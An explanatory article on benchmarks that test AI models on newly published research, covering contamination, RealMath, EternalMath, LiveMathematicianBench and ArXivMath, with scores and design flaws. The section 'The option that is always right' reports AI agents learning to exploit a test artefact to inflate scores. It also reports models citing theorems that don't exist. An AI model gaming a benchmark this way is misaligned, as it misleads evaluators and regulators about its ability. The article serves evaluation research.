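# AI benchmarks built from newly published research

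## Why test AI models on research published after their training

Benchmarks built from newly published research are meant to show whether an AI model can reach a result that was not in its training data. Their problems come from papers, code repositories and datasets that appeared after the model's training ended. Benchmark makers extract problems with checkable answers, score models on them, and add new ones as more research comes out. Such benchmarks now exist in mathematics, theoretical computer science, software, biomedicine and machine learning.

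An AI benchmark is a set of test problems, each with a reference answer, and a metric that scores a model's answers against the reference answers. For a problem taken from a research paper, the reference answer is the paper's finding. Companies quote benchmark scores when they launch models, and the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including the one for classifying general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. An inflated score can therefore mislead regulators as well as customers.

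### How a test leaks into training data

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's Claude 3 models, for example, came out in March 2024 with a cutoff of August 2023. Cutoffs can be uncertain because some developers don't publish them. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 problems from theoretical computer science, sorts its results by assumed cutoffs for each family of models and warns that publication dates alone cannot rule out a leak into the training data.

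Most benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. If a benchmark was there before a model's training cutoff, the model may well have trained on it. This is a form of contamination, in which a test problem or its answer reaches the model before or during the test, so that the score overstates the model's ability. A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. The examiner can't tell from the scores which student used the key.

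The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a US competition for strong high-school students. Each year it has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it. That made the 2024 papers a popular test for AI models. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on those papers with their scores on the 2025 papers. Because one year's papers might have been harder, it used human contestants' results to estimate what 2024 score to expect from a given 2025 score. This assumes that contestants at the same percentile should be about equally strong in either year. Many models beat the expected 2024 score by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40%.

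The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody inspected the training data and 30 problems a year is a small sample. But Balunovic and colleagues ran the same comparison on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest, and found a much smaller gap, as one would expect if training sets contained fewer copies of its problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides more direct evidence. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 faults in open-source Python projects that programmers had already fixed. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could give the line numbers of a change from the task's identification number alone. GPT-5 had the answers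 and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### Secret, rewritten or newer questions

Test makers usually protect a benchmark by keeping the questions secret, rewriting them, or using questions newer than the model.

Keeping a benchmark secret is expensive because someone has to write questions that exist nowhere else. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Outsiders also cannot check the results, and the owner can give access to some companies and not others, as Balunovic and colleagues complain. Angulo and colleagues also argue that withholding a test blocks only one of five ways an answer can reach a model, the leak of the test item itself. Their example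 is a private genomics benchmark written from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but ordinary web crawls included the reports. Any benchmark made from published papers has this weakness, even if its questions stay private.

Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones, because a program can paraphrase a question, translate it, shuffle the answer options or generate a similar problem. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such strategies in a controlled trial. They took ten models that showed no sign of having seen five benchmarks, trained them on those benchmarks, and then tested them on rewritten versions. A good rewrite has to score high on two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions that an uncontaminated model gets right or wrong both before and after the rewriting. Contamination resistance is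 the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it has trained on the originals.

Fidelity and resistance to contamination can conflict. An unchanged benchmark has perfect fidelity but may have little resistance, while replacing a set of arithmetic problems with a history quiz would give high resistance but little fidelity. None of the 20 rewriting strategies was significantly more resistant than no rewriting across all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. The models tested had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest models. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix an old benchmark with a paraphrasing program.

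A problem that did not exist when the developer collected a model's training data cannot be in that data. The test can therefore be fully public, so anyone can rerun it. But it needs a regular supply of new questions, because a question is new only to models with earlier training cutoffs, and each new model release leaves fewer questions that qualify. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, classes time-updated tests as a mitigation that needs continuous maintenance, since a benchmark that is uncontaminated today may be in tomorrow's web crawl.

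Recent questions are not always original. Balunovic and colleagues searched online for the 2025 competition problems and found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems, mostly easy ones, and one HMMT problem were already there in a similar form. Research papers should be less prone to this, since people mostly write them to report new results.

### The first refreshed benchmarks

Jain, Han and colleagues introduced *LiveCodeBench* in March 2024. It collects problems from the regular contests on three competitive-programming websites and tags each with its contest date. It scores a model only on problems from after the model's training cutoff, or from after the model's release if the developer gives no cutoff. By May 2024 the collection had 511 problems.

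The date tags also worked well for detecting leaks. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model solved roughly 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, one of the three sites, and close to none of those from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released its models. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another of the sites, stayed fairly level over the same months, whereas a general decline in ability would have lowered scores on both.

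LiveBench followed in June 2024 and covered a broader range of subjects: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a schedule in which about a sixth of the questions are replaced each month, so the whole test turns over in roughly six months. The newest questions are held back for a month so that part of the test is always private. Later projects have varied this schedule. Each dated batch of problems in such a benchmark is an edition, and the refresh cadence is how often new editions appear and how soon old ones are removed. Because the benchmark needs continual updating, White and colleagues limited the work to about 50 models and 200 questions a month.

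LiveBench already used text from research papers. In one task, the model had to correct spelling mistakes that a program had inserted into the abstract of a recent paper, without changing anything else. Later benchmarks instead use the papers' findings.

### From a paper to a test problem

Benchmark makers follow a broadly similar procedure across fields. They gather papers, code changes or datasets that appeared after the training cutoffs of the models under test, then look in each for a claim that could serve as a question. Most papers have none. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, which has grown since 2025 into a platform with several research benchmarks. For one of these, ArXivMath, a language model reads the abstracts of new papers and discards around 95% of them.

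The maker then turns the claim into a problem. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a theorem about Peisert graphs, a family of networks with q points, where q has to be a number of a particular form. The theorem states that such a network has q(q−1)(q−5)/48 triangles. The question states the condition on q and asks for the number of triangles, and the formula becomes the reference answer. But the question is of little use if the solver doesn't have the definition of a Peisert graph. MathArena therefore requires each question to be self-contained, meaning that it states every definition and assumption needed to solve it without the source paper. RealMath instead supplies the part of the paper that comes before the theorem.

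A model then removes candidates with answers that are guessable or appear in the accompanying text. The second problem is common because introductions often state the main theorem early. A person reviews the remaining problems. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues checked the problems from their automated steps by hand and rejected about 6%. An ArXivMath edition takes about $100 in model fees and one day of human review, which is little compared with a $500,000 prize pool.

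Each model runs inside a harness, software that gives it tools and files and lets it work in repeated steps. In MathArena's current set-up, GPT-6 Astra works through OpenAI's coding program Codex, with Python and an algebra package but no internet connection, because the answers are in public papers. The conditions of a run can change a score considerably. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of 75 data-science competitions on which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts at each, it reached that standard at least once in 34.1% of the competitions.

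A verifier determines whether an answer is right. It can be a program that compares formulas, a set of software tests, a proof checker, a person or a language model, which is then called a model judge. MathArena at first used a program to test whether the tested model's formula was algebraically equal to the reference answer, and a model judge to assess the answer separately. A person reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. Since August 2026, ArXivMath has used only a model judge, which agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of earlier responses.

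That figure depends on the judge having the reference answer, and judging without it is much harder. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry system, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

The last step is to retire the problems, which ArXivMath does after three months. One reason is leaks, and the other is saturation, when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. On MathArena's 2025 competitions with numerical answers, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 averaged 91.3%, 90.6% and 90.4%, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so their order was not meaningful. MathArena has since retired its competition sets. Benchmarks can saturate quickly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that the best scores on SWE-bench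 Pro, the intended successor to SWE-bench Verified, had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that contamination makes the problem worse, because the useful information in a score then comes from the few problems that are still both hard and unleaked.

### Most results have no cheap check

The hardest part of building these benchmarks is finding questions to ask, because most research results do not come with an answer that a machine can check easily. In one run of the RealMath procedure on about 4,000 mathematics papers from 2022, the software found 14,747 theorems. Only 407 had a single fixed answer, and 280 of those were usable as questions, which is under 2% of the theorems found.

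The discarded theorems include interesting ones. Suppose a paper proves that some quantity is always below 1/2. A model that answers "below 1" is correct but less precise. A model that answers "below 0.4" has either made a mistake or improved on the paper, and a mathematician would have to determine which. Other theorems prove that an object exists without identifying it. A theorem that settled whether P equals NP, the major open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, would have a one-word answer, and all the interest would be in the proof.

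Ding and colleagues regard formal proof assistants, programs that check every logical step of a proof, as the purest case of an automatic check, but someone must first translate the statement into the program's language. Software is usually checked with tests, which can be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, a solution could pass only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description.

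Each benchmark includes only research that its verifier can check. How well a score on that research reflects ability on the rest is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is meant to test whether models can fix reported software issues. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and considers the benchmark a test of simple edits to existing code.

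Questions taken from papers leave out a large part of research, because a researcher has already picked the problem and established that it has a neat answer. In their survey of how people evaluate automated research, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues rank evaluations on five levels, from surface plausibility at the bottom to scientific contribution at the top. They place most of the benchmarks they rank on the second level, correctness on a defined task under stated conditions, and none on the fifth.

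## RealMath and its successors: turning theorems into questions with one exact answer

RealMath, which Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich released in May 2025, keeps only theorems that give one exact answer, such as a number or a formula. This makes answers easy to mark but excludes most mathematical results. Two benchmarks from 2026 use other formats. EternalMath turns each theorem into a small program that generates problems and computes their answers. LiveMathematicianBench uses multiple choice, which lets it include bounds and existence theorems, but a flaw in its design allows a model to score well without doing much mathematics.

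### From 4,000 papers to 280 questions

RealMath's software downloads the source files of papers from arXiv, the website where mathematicians commonly post papers before journal publication. A language model, by default OpenAI's o3-mini, then picks out theorems with a fixed answer, turns each into a question and removes trivial questions. The table gives the counts for a run on papers from May to September 2022.

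| Stage | What is left |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect papers | 4,000 papers |
| 2. Download source files | 3,922 papers |
| 3. Find theorems and keep those with a fixed answer | 407 of 14,747 theorems |
| 4. Write questions and answers | 401 questions |
| 5. Remove trivial questions | 280 questions |

The third stage discards 97% of the theorems. Overall, it takes about 14 papers to produce one question.

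The instructions for the third stage allow the model to keep an exact formula, a limit, a maximum with its value, or a count of solutions. It must reject inequalities and bounds, which have no single correct answer. It must also reject theorems that place a problem in a complexity class (a group of problems of similar difficulty), because the problem also belongs to every larger class.

Existence theorems are also discarded. One example concerns convex bodies, which are solid shapes without dents or holes. For any such body, some linear transformation brings its surface area, relative to its volume, down to a stated limit. The transformation differs from body to body and the theorem gives no formula for it, so there is nothing to compare a model's answer with.

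Some theorems can be turned into questions only in an odd form, with answers a model could guess. If a theorem shows that an equation has exactly one solution without giving it, the question asks how many solutions there are, and the answer is 1. If a theorem states that two complicated expressions are equal, the question asks for the difference between them, and the answer is 0. The last stage, which is meant to catch guessable answers among other faults, removed 121 of the 401 questions.

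### One theorem, converted

The theorem about Peisert graphs requires the number of points, q, to be an even power of a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the smallest possible values of q are 9, 49 and 81. The question states this condition and asks for the number of cliques of order 3, or triangles, as a function of q. The reference answer is q(q−1)(q−5)/48, which gives 9 × 8 × 4 / 48 = 6 triangles for q = 9.

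A theorem from a research paper can still make a fairly easy question. Here, a solver who knows the standard properties of these graphs can derive the formula quickly. Each point has (q−1)/2 neighbours, so there are q(q−1)/4 edges. The two ends of any edge share (q−5)/4 neighbours, and each shared neighbour completes a triangle. Multiplying the number of edges by the number of shared neighbours counts every triangle three times, once for each edge, so the solver divides by 3.

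GPT-4o grades the answers, accepting any formula mathematically equivalent to the reference answer and rejecting those that are only mostly right. Only the final answer counts, so a correct guess scores the same as an answer backed by a proof.

### Which mathematics gets through

The full mathematics set has 633 questions from more than 9,000 papers that appeared from May to September 2022 and from December 2024 to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues added 111 questions from computer science papers and 542 from Mathematics Stack Exchange, a website where people mostly ask about university-level mathematics. When checking by hand, they threw out 35 questions from the mathematics papers (5.2%) and nine from the computer science papers (7.5%) because these had no unique answer. They assumed that the theorems were correct, although many of the papers had not yet been peer reviewed.

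Requiring a unique answer changes the mix of subjects. Of the 2022 questions, 29% are in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and 10% are in number theory. Only about 1% concern partial differential equations, a large field in which many theorems are estimates or existence results. Zhang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to differences between fields in the number of papers, the number of theorems per paper, and the share of theorems with fixed answers. The share of combinatorics grows as the pipeline proceeds. Probability accounts for only 3% of the 2022 questions, although *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research, describes RealMath as skewed towards fields such as probability and statistics.

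Turning a theorem into a question with one exact answer also changes the task. A mathematician proving a theorem usually knows the statement and has to find the argument. In a RealMath question, the model has to supply a missing part of the statement, and its argument isn't graded. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in ArXivMath, which also asks for a single final answer and so cannot measure the ability to write complete proofs.

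Requiring one exact answer excludes much of the available material. *LemmaBench* (2026) instead asks models to prove lemmas, the smaller results used to prove a theorem, and obtains hundreds of problems from one week of papers. It estimates that benchmarks with automatically checkable answers yield tens of problems a month.

### The 2025 scores, with and without the paper

OpenAI's o3 did best on the questions from papers, with 49.1% in mathematics and 44.1% in computer science. The smaller o4-mini scored 43.4% and 42.3%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 12.5% and 7.2%. On the Stack Exchange questions, o3 and o4-mini both reached about 71%. These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

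Accuracy also varies widely with question difficulty. Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions by how many of four older models could answer them. On the mathematics papers, o3 solved 97.5% of the easy questions and 27.9% of the hard ones, which none of the four had solved. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard questions. RealMath doesn't select for difficulty, because it is meant to reflect ordinary research.

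By 2026 this kind of question was becoming too easy. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with unique answers between April and mid-May. It concludes that exercise-style questions based on public research have reached their limits as a test of the best models.

RealMath's scores also depend on how much of the source paper the model sees. The text before the theorem supplies definitions and notation, but it can reveal the answer, and the filter for such cases relies on a language model.

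Zhang and colleagues removed the text from the computer science questions to see how much it mattered. The score of o4-mini fell from 42.3% (47 of 111 correct) to 21.6% (24 of 111). The researchers were surprised that it stayed so high. They found that models could often work out what an undefined symbol meant from how the question used it.

Another possible explanation is that o4-mini memorized some of the computer science papers during training, since they date from May 2022 to October 2023, well before its release in 2025. It may also have memorized some of the mathematics papers from 2022.

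The 23 lost answers are also hard to interpret. In some questions, the notation made no sense without the paper. One asks for the value of "gcover(BF(r))" without defining it. Other questions were clear but too hard without the paper's intermediate results and sample proofs. An answer leaked in the introduction would have the same effect on the score, and the experiment cannot separate these three causes.

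### EternalMath: problems from a program

In *EternalMath* (January 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues described a way to get many problems from one theorem. They extracted at most two or three theorems from each of about 400 recent papers. A model rewrote each theorem as a template, a problem with adjustable numbers, yielding 891 templates. Another model translated the templates into Python scripts that pick values for the numbers, fill in the problem and compute the answer.

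One template uses a theorem by Mahdi Ebrahimi about a graph whose points are the possible orderings of n objects. Two orderings are joined if a single cycle through all n objects turns one into the other. A graph's energy is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix, the table that records which points are joined. If n is prime, the energy of this graph is 2^(n−1) × (n−1)!, where (n−1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n−1. In one generated problem, n is 181 and the answer has 384 digits.

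Changing n gives a new problem with a new answer, so memorising the 384-digit number doesn't help a model when n is 191. It can still answer every version if it has learned the formula.

Ma and colleagues print 4 × 180! as one wrong response to the problem. The model had found that the energy for n = 3 is 8, or 4 × 2!, and assumed that the factor of 4 would stay the same. That rule already fails for n = 5, where it gives 96 but the true energy is 384. A model with Python could compute the energy for n = 3, 5 and 7, divide by (n−1)! and get 4, 16 and 64, which suggests the correct factor, 2^(n−1). Mathematicians also find conjectures this way, but they then have to prove them, whereas the guess alone would get full marks on EternalMath.

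The executable scripts provide limited verification. The one in this example only evaluates the paper's formula. The automatic checks confirm that n is an allowed prime, that the code runs and that the result is positive, but they would not detect a mistake in the theorem or in a model's reading of it. An independent check was possible here, because the graph for n = 5 has only 120 points and a computer can calculate its energy directly. Better evidence comes from an audit in which experts solved 100 randomly chosen problems themselves and agreed with 98 of the answers.

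The best model in the January 2026 tests, GPT-5.2, scored 49.4%, and most others scored below 40%. GPT-5.2's score is not comparable to o3's nearly identical score on RealMath's mathematics papers, because Ma and colleagues dropped every problem that all five of their trial models solved. They also labelled a problem hard if at most one of the five solved it, which partly explains why no model scored above 7.7% on the hard problems.

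Two further experiments investigated why the models failed. In one, access to Python raised GPT-5.2's score only from 49.4% to 51.6%. This fits a manual review in which 26 of 246 errors were calculation slips. In the other, the models received the relevant theorem, definitions and extracts from the paper, and again improved only slightly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the failures come more from weak reasoning than from a lack of specialised knowledge.

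The second result is puzzling, and it contrasts with RealMath, where o4-mini got about twice as many answers right with the paper as without it. In the graph example, a model given the theorem only has to recognise the graph and insert n = 181. Perhaps most templates require more steps. Faulty reference answers could explain some of the failures, but the audit's 2% error rate is too low to explain many.

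### LiveMathematicianBench: find the strongest true statement

*LiveMathematicianBench* includes many of the theorems that the other two benchmarks leave out. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise RealMath for excluding common research tasks such as finding asymptotic bounds. Their April 2026 benchmark has 177 multiple-choice questions from papers that appeared between November 2025 and February 2026. Most ask for the strongest statement that holds under given conditions. Of the five options, one is correct, one is true but weaker, and three are meant to be false.

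This solves RealMath's problem with bounds. If a quantity is always below 1/2, "below 1" can now be a true but weaker option and "below 0.4" a false one, and a computer only has to compare letters. To make the wrong options convincing, the model that writes them is given a short outline of the proof and changes a detail the proof depends on, such as an exponent or the order of two conditions.

A well-known weakness of multiple choice is that a model can test each option against the question and eliminate the ones that fail, without deriving the result. He and colleagues therefore altered 85 of the 177 questions. They replaced the correct statement with an option stating that one of the other options is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. They call these questions substitution-resistant.

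One of them concerns hyperbolic lattices, which are regular grids of points with a particular way of measuring length. Each contains a part called its exceptional lattice. The source paper proves that if the whole lattice has rank (dimension) at least 46, its exceptional lattice is trivial, meaning that it has rank 0. The altered question does not offer this statement on its own. It does offer a weaker true statement, that the exceptional lattice has rank at most 11. To answer correctly, a model has to work out that the weaker statement is true and that a stronger one can be proved.

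Scores fell sharply on the altered questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.4% of the ordinary questions correctly and 17.6% of the altered ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, which was still the best result on the altered set. Guessing at random among five options would average 20%, or 17 of the 85 altered questions. Gemini got 15 right, which is too close to 17 to count as worse than chance. GPT-5.4 got 26, which is probably better than chance.

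He et al. take the drop as evidence that models rely heavily on testing the options. This is plausible, since Gemini did well when the correct statement was among them. But a model that scores near 20% isn't necessarily guessing. A model that recognised the weaker statement as true and chose it every time would score zero, so a mixture of these choices and correct answers can produce the same score as random choice.

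Some of the questions are also doubtful. In the lattice question, one option states that the exceptional lattice is trivial, which the paper proves, but He and colleagues count the option as false because it also says that the proof needs no case-by-case analysis. A model that had found the right theorem might well choose that option.

Another question comes from a theorem that guarantees at least k/2 number fields of a certain kind in a given range. One answer option raises this to (k+1)/2, and He and colleagues call it false because the paper's construction gives no more than k/2. But a construction that guarantees k/2 doesn't rule out a higher number. When k is odd, the two bounds are equivalent, because the number of fields must be a whole number. A third question uses a 1976 theorem quoted in a recent paper, so the result is not new to any model.

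These three are among the paper's 13 examples, and He and colleagues reviewed all 177 questions by hand. Their selection method may have made such faults more common, because they ran a strong model on a larger pool and kept versions it answered incorrectly. A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong, and this filter keeps both kinds of question.

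Models did better when they also received the proof outline. GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 41.8% to 53.7%, and Gemini's from 43.5% to 57.1%. According to He and colleagues, this suggests that models can use a proof strategy without the details. But the outlines sometimes contain the answer. For example, the outline for the lattice question includes the fact that the exceptional lattice is zero in every case.

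### The option that is always right

The substitution-resistant questions have a more serious problem. The special option appears only where it has replaced the correct statement, so whenever it appears, it is the right answer. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a study of software that automatically improves an AI agent's harness, split the questions into 35 for practice and 124 for testing. The option appeared in 21 of the practice questions and 53 of the test questions, and was correct every time. All three systems in the study found the pattern.

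Someone who knows no mathematics could choose this option wherever it appears and guess at random elsewhere. They would get all 85 altered questions right and about 18 of the other 92, for a score of roughly 58%. That is higher than any model scored in April 2026.

AI agents have learned the trick from practice questions. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) reproduces an agent's written advice to itself that the special option is usually correct. In *KV-Skill* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32.3% to 77.2% after it learned a single procedure, ranking the options by strength and checking their exact conditions. GPT-5.5, a far more capable model, had scored 37.6% without such help. A jump that large probably reflects the test's design more than mathematical ability.

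In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (December 2026), Jin, Du and colleagues gave Anthropic's Sonnet 5 written advice that another model had derived from practice questions. Sonnet 5's score rose by 6.6 points on the 53 test questions with the special option and fell by 4.9 points on the other 71, so its overall score barely changed. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.2% without advice and up to 61.6% with it in the simplest harness.

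The low scores from April therefore apply only to models that had not learned the pattern, and a higher score since then may only mean that a model has learned it. Scores on the ordinary questions are safer to compare. To fix the altered questions, the benchmark's makers would have to use the special option as a wrong answer about four times as often as they use it as the right one. Choosing it whenever it appears would then be right only 20% of the time.

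## ArXivMath: a new set of questions from arXiv every month

Like RealMath questions, each ArXivMath question has a single exact answer taken from a recent paper. The MathArena team at ETH Zurich produces a new edition every month, so it can change the test as models improve. The team rebuilt the test in August 2026, when the best models were already answering about 90% of the questions correctly, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still got 96.5% of the new August questions right. When scores are that high, errors in the test can lower a model's score as much as the model's own errors do.

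### The original method: questions from abstracts

Each edition draws on one month of papers. At first, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated questions from the abstracts alone, one for each abstract that stated a result with a single checkable answer. Abstracts usually present a paper's central result, so the questions avoided side issues. This produced roughly 200 candidate questions a month.

The same model then checked each candidate and threw out questions that a solver couldn't answer without the paper. Abstracts often omit technical assumptions, so Gemini also read the full paper and added any conditions that the question lacked. Many papers confirm or extend a known conjecture, and a model could answer questions about them from memory, so Gemini discarded questions whose answers a solver could reasonably infer from earlier work.

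It also dropped papers that mentioned using AI in the research and searched the web to confirm that the authors had published other work in the field. Dekoninck and colleagues expected more errors and badly specified problems in papers by non-experts. Finally, a member of the team reviewed the remaining questions and removed any that seemed doubtful, leaving about 30 a month.

These questions varied widely in difficulty. Every attempt at one from January 2026 was correct. It concerns shapes made of n unit squares joined edge to edge, and asks for the maximum number of holes, as a fraction of n, when n is very large and no hole's boundary touches another hole's or the outer edge. The source paper gives precise bounds on the number of holes, but the question asks only for the limit, 1/3, which can be found with much cruder estimates.

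A question from December 2025 was much harder. It concerns networks of points joined by one-way arrows, with at most four arrows meeting at any point and never two in opposite directions between the same pair. The task is to find what fraction of the points one must remove, in the worst case, so that no route along the arrows leads back to its start. A network of five points, each joined to all the others, shows that the fraction is at least 2/5, and 89.6% of attempts gave that answer. The correct answer is 3/7, which a network of only seven points attains.

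Many of the wrong answers cited theorems that don't exist. In over half of its responses, Gemini 3 Flash credited the 2/5 bound to a 1988 proof by Speckenmeyer, who worked on graphs in the 1980s but didn't prove this bound. The correct answers included a seven-point network that needs three removals, but none validly proved that every other network needs at most the same fraction. They still got full marks because ArXivMath grades only the final answer.

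### Why MathArena rebuilt the test

On the 103 questions from January to April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 74.1%. In July, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 90.8% on the 49 questions of the June edition. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.4% on the earlier questions and 66.0% on June's, so the June questions were probably not easier, and most of the rise reflects better models.

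The original method used only abstracts, so it also could not produce questions from papers whose abstracts mention determining an exact value but do not give it.

The rule against AI-assisted research had excluded a few papers from MathArena, but it would now also have excluded many more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. The prompts for the new method don't contain this rule.

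The new method has four steps:

1. **Screening.** A model reads each title and abstract and decides whether the paper deserves a full reading. It rejects about 95% of papers.
2. **Extraction.** A model reads the complete source file of each remaining paper and writes either one question or none. It must also quote the passages that support the answer.
3. **Verification.** A model receives the question and the supporting passages, but not the reference answer. It works out the answer independently and checks, among other things, that the question has exactly one answer and doesn't give it away.
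4. **Human review.** A person checks the questions that remain.

The August edition had 57 questions, September's had 53 and October's had 47, so the $100 in model fees for an edition comes to around $2 per question.

The verifier relies on passages from the paper, so it can catch a question that misstates the paper but is less likely to catch an error in the paper itself.

### Preferring results that nobody expected

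The new method prioritizes papers that settle an open question, especially when the answer is surprising. The screening model must accept any paper that disproves a conjecture, decides between competing conjectures, answers an open question in the negative or contradicts an earlier prediction. The question written from such a paper must be about that result, and MathArena drops the paper if the result cannot be turned into a question with an exact answer. In the August edition, 25 of the 57 questions are about resolved open questions.

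This preference exists because only the answer is graded. Suppose a paper proves a famous conjecture about the value of some constant. A model can get full marks by repeating the conjectured value, without proving anything. If the paper instead disproves the conjecture, repeating that value gives a wrong answer. Under its instructions, the screening model should reject most papers that only prove a known candidate answer is right rather than discover a new one.

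The drawback is that the questions are a less typical sample of mathematics, since most new theorems don't overturn expectations. The prompts are also public, so a developer could train a model to distrust the expected answer on this test. That would be less damaging than the flaw in LiveMathematicianBench, where one option was correct whenever it appeared, because distrusting the expected answer rules out one candidate without supplying the right answer.

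The questions also come from a different mix of fields than RealMath's, where combinatorics had the largest share. From August to October, geometry and topology made up the largest share of ArXivMath's source papers, at 30.6%.

### How a model takes the test

Before the redesign, models answered without any tools. They now work in a coding harness with Python and the mathematics program SageMath, but still without an internet connection.

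The prompt describes each question as an open problem and tells the model to attempt it anyway. The source paper has already solved the question, but calling it open may help stop models from giving up or treating an old conjecture as the answer. If the model can't find a solution, the prompt asks for its best guess, and a correct guess gets full credit.

Access to tools may not matter much for these questions. On the June edition, Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them. The difference is one answer out of 196, from four runs of 49 questions.

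The choice of harness also seems to matter little. Dekoninck and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on the August questions in three harnesses, and it scored 40.4%, 41.5% and 42.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 45.3% on the September questions in each of three harnesses and 48.1% in a fourth. The Gemini runs cost $0.83 to $0.92 per attempt at a question, or about $50 for one pass through the August edition.

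The original marking program looked for a formula in a specially formatted box, so it could reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never used the box, however detailed the instructions were, so MathArena added a follow-up message asking models to restate badly formatted answers. The program and the model judge used alongside it disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers.

The judge, which has been used alone since August, must treat the reference answer as correct, accept equivalent formulas and ignore errors in the explanation. It agrees with the correct labels 99.65% of the time, so it makes about one error in 285 answers, or about one for every five times a model takes the August edition.

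### Scores from August to October 2026

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five models.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

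GPT-6.1 Sol came first in all three editions. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon changed places between August and September, and there isn't enough data to tell which is better. The margins of error range from about 5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 13 for the lower-scoring models.

Even these margins are probably too narrow. Dekoninck and colleagues calculate them as if every attempt were independent, but most of the scores include two attempts at each question, and a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. The formula also works badly near 100%, where it gives GPT-6.1 Sol a range of 91.7% to 101.3% for August.

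Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 19 points lower on the October questions than on August's, a drop that is probably too large to be due to chance alone. The October questions may have been harder, although Gemini 4 Argon did about as well on both sets.

The redesign leaves the top models little room to score higher, since GPT-6.1 Sol's scores match or exceed the level Opus 5 reached in June. The test is more informative about lower-ranked models, whose scores are far apart.

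### Does it matter which model writes the questions?

A model that writes test questions could give itself an advantage, for instance by choosing the kinds of results it tends to get right. To check for this, Dekoninck and colleagues had three models each produce 65 questions from September's papers. Four models then tried every question twice, without tools. Each column below covers one set of questions.

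| Solver | Written by GPT-6.1 Sol | Written by Opus 5.5 | Written by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 83.8% | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.5% | 60.8% | 47.7% |

The solvers ranked in the same order on all three sets, with little sign that models had an advantage on their own questions. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on its own questions, but only by about three points. Gemini 4 Argon did much worse on its own questions than on the others.

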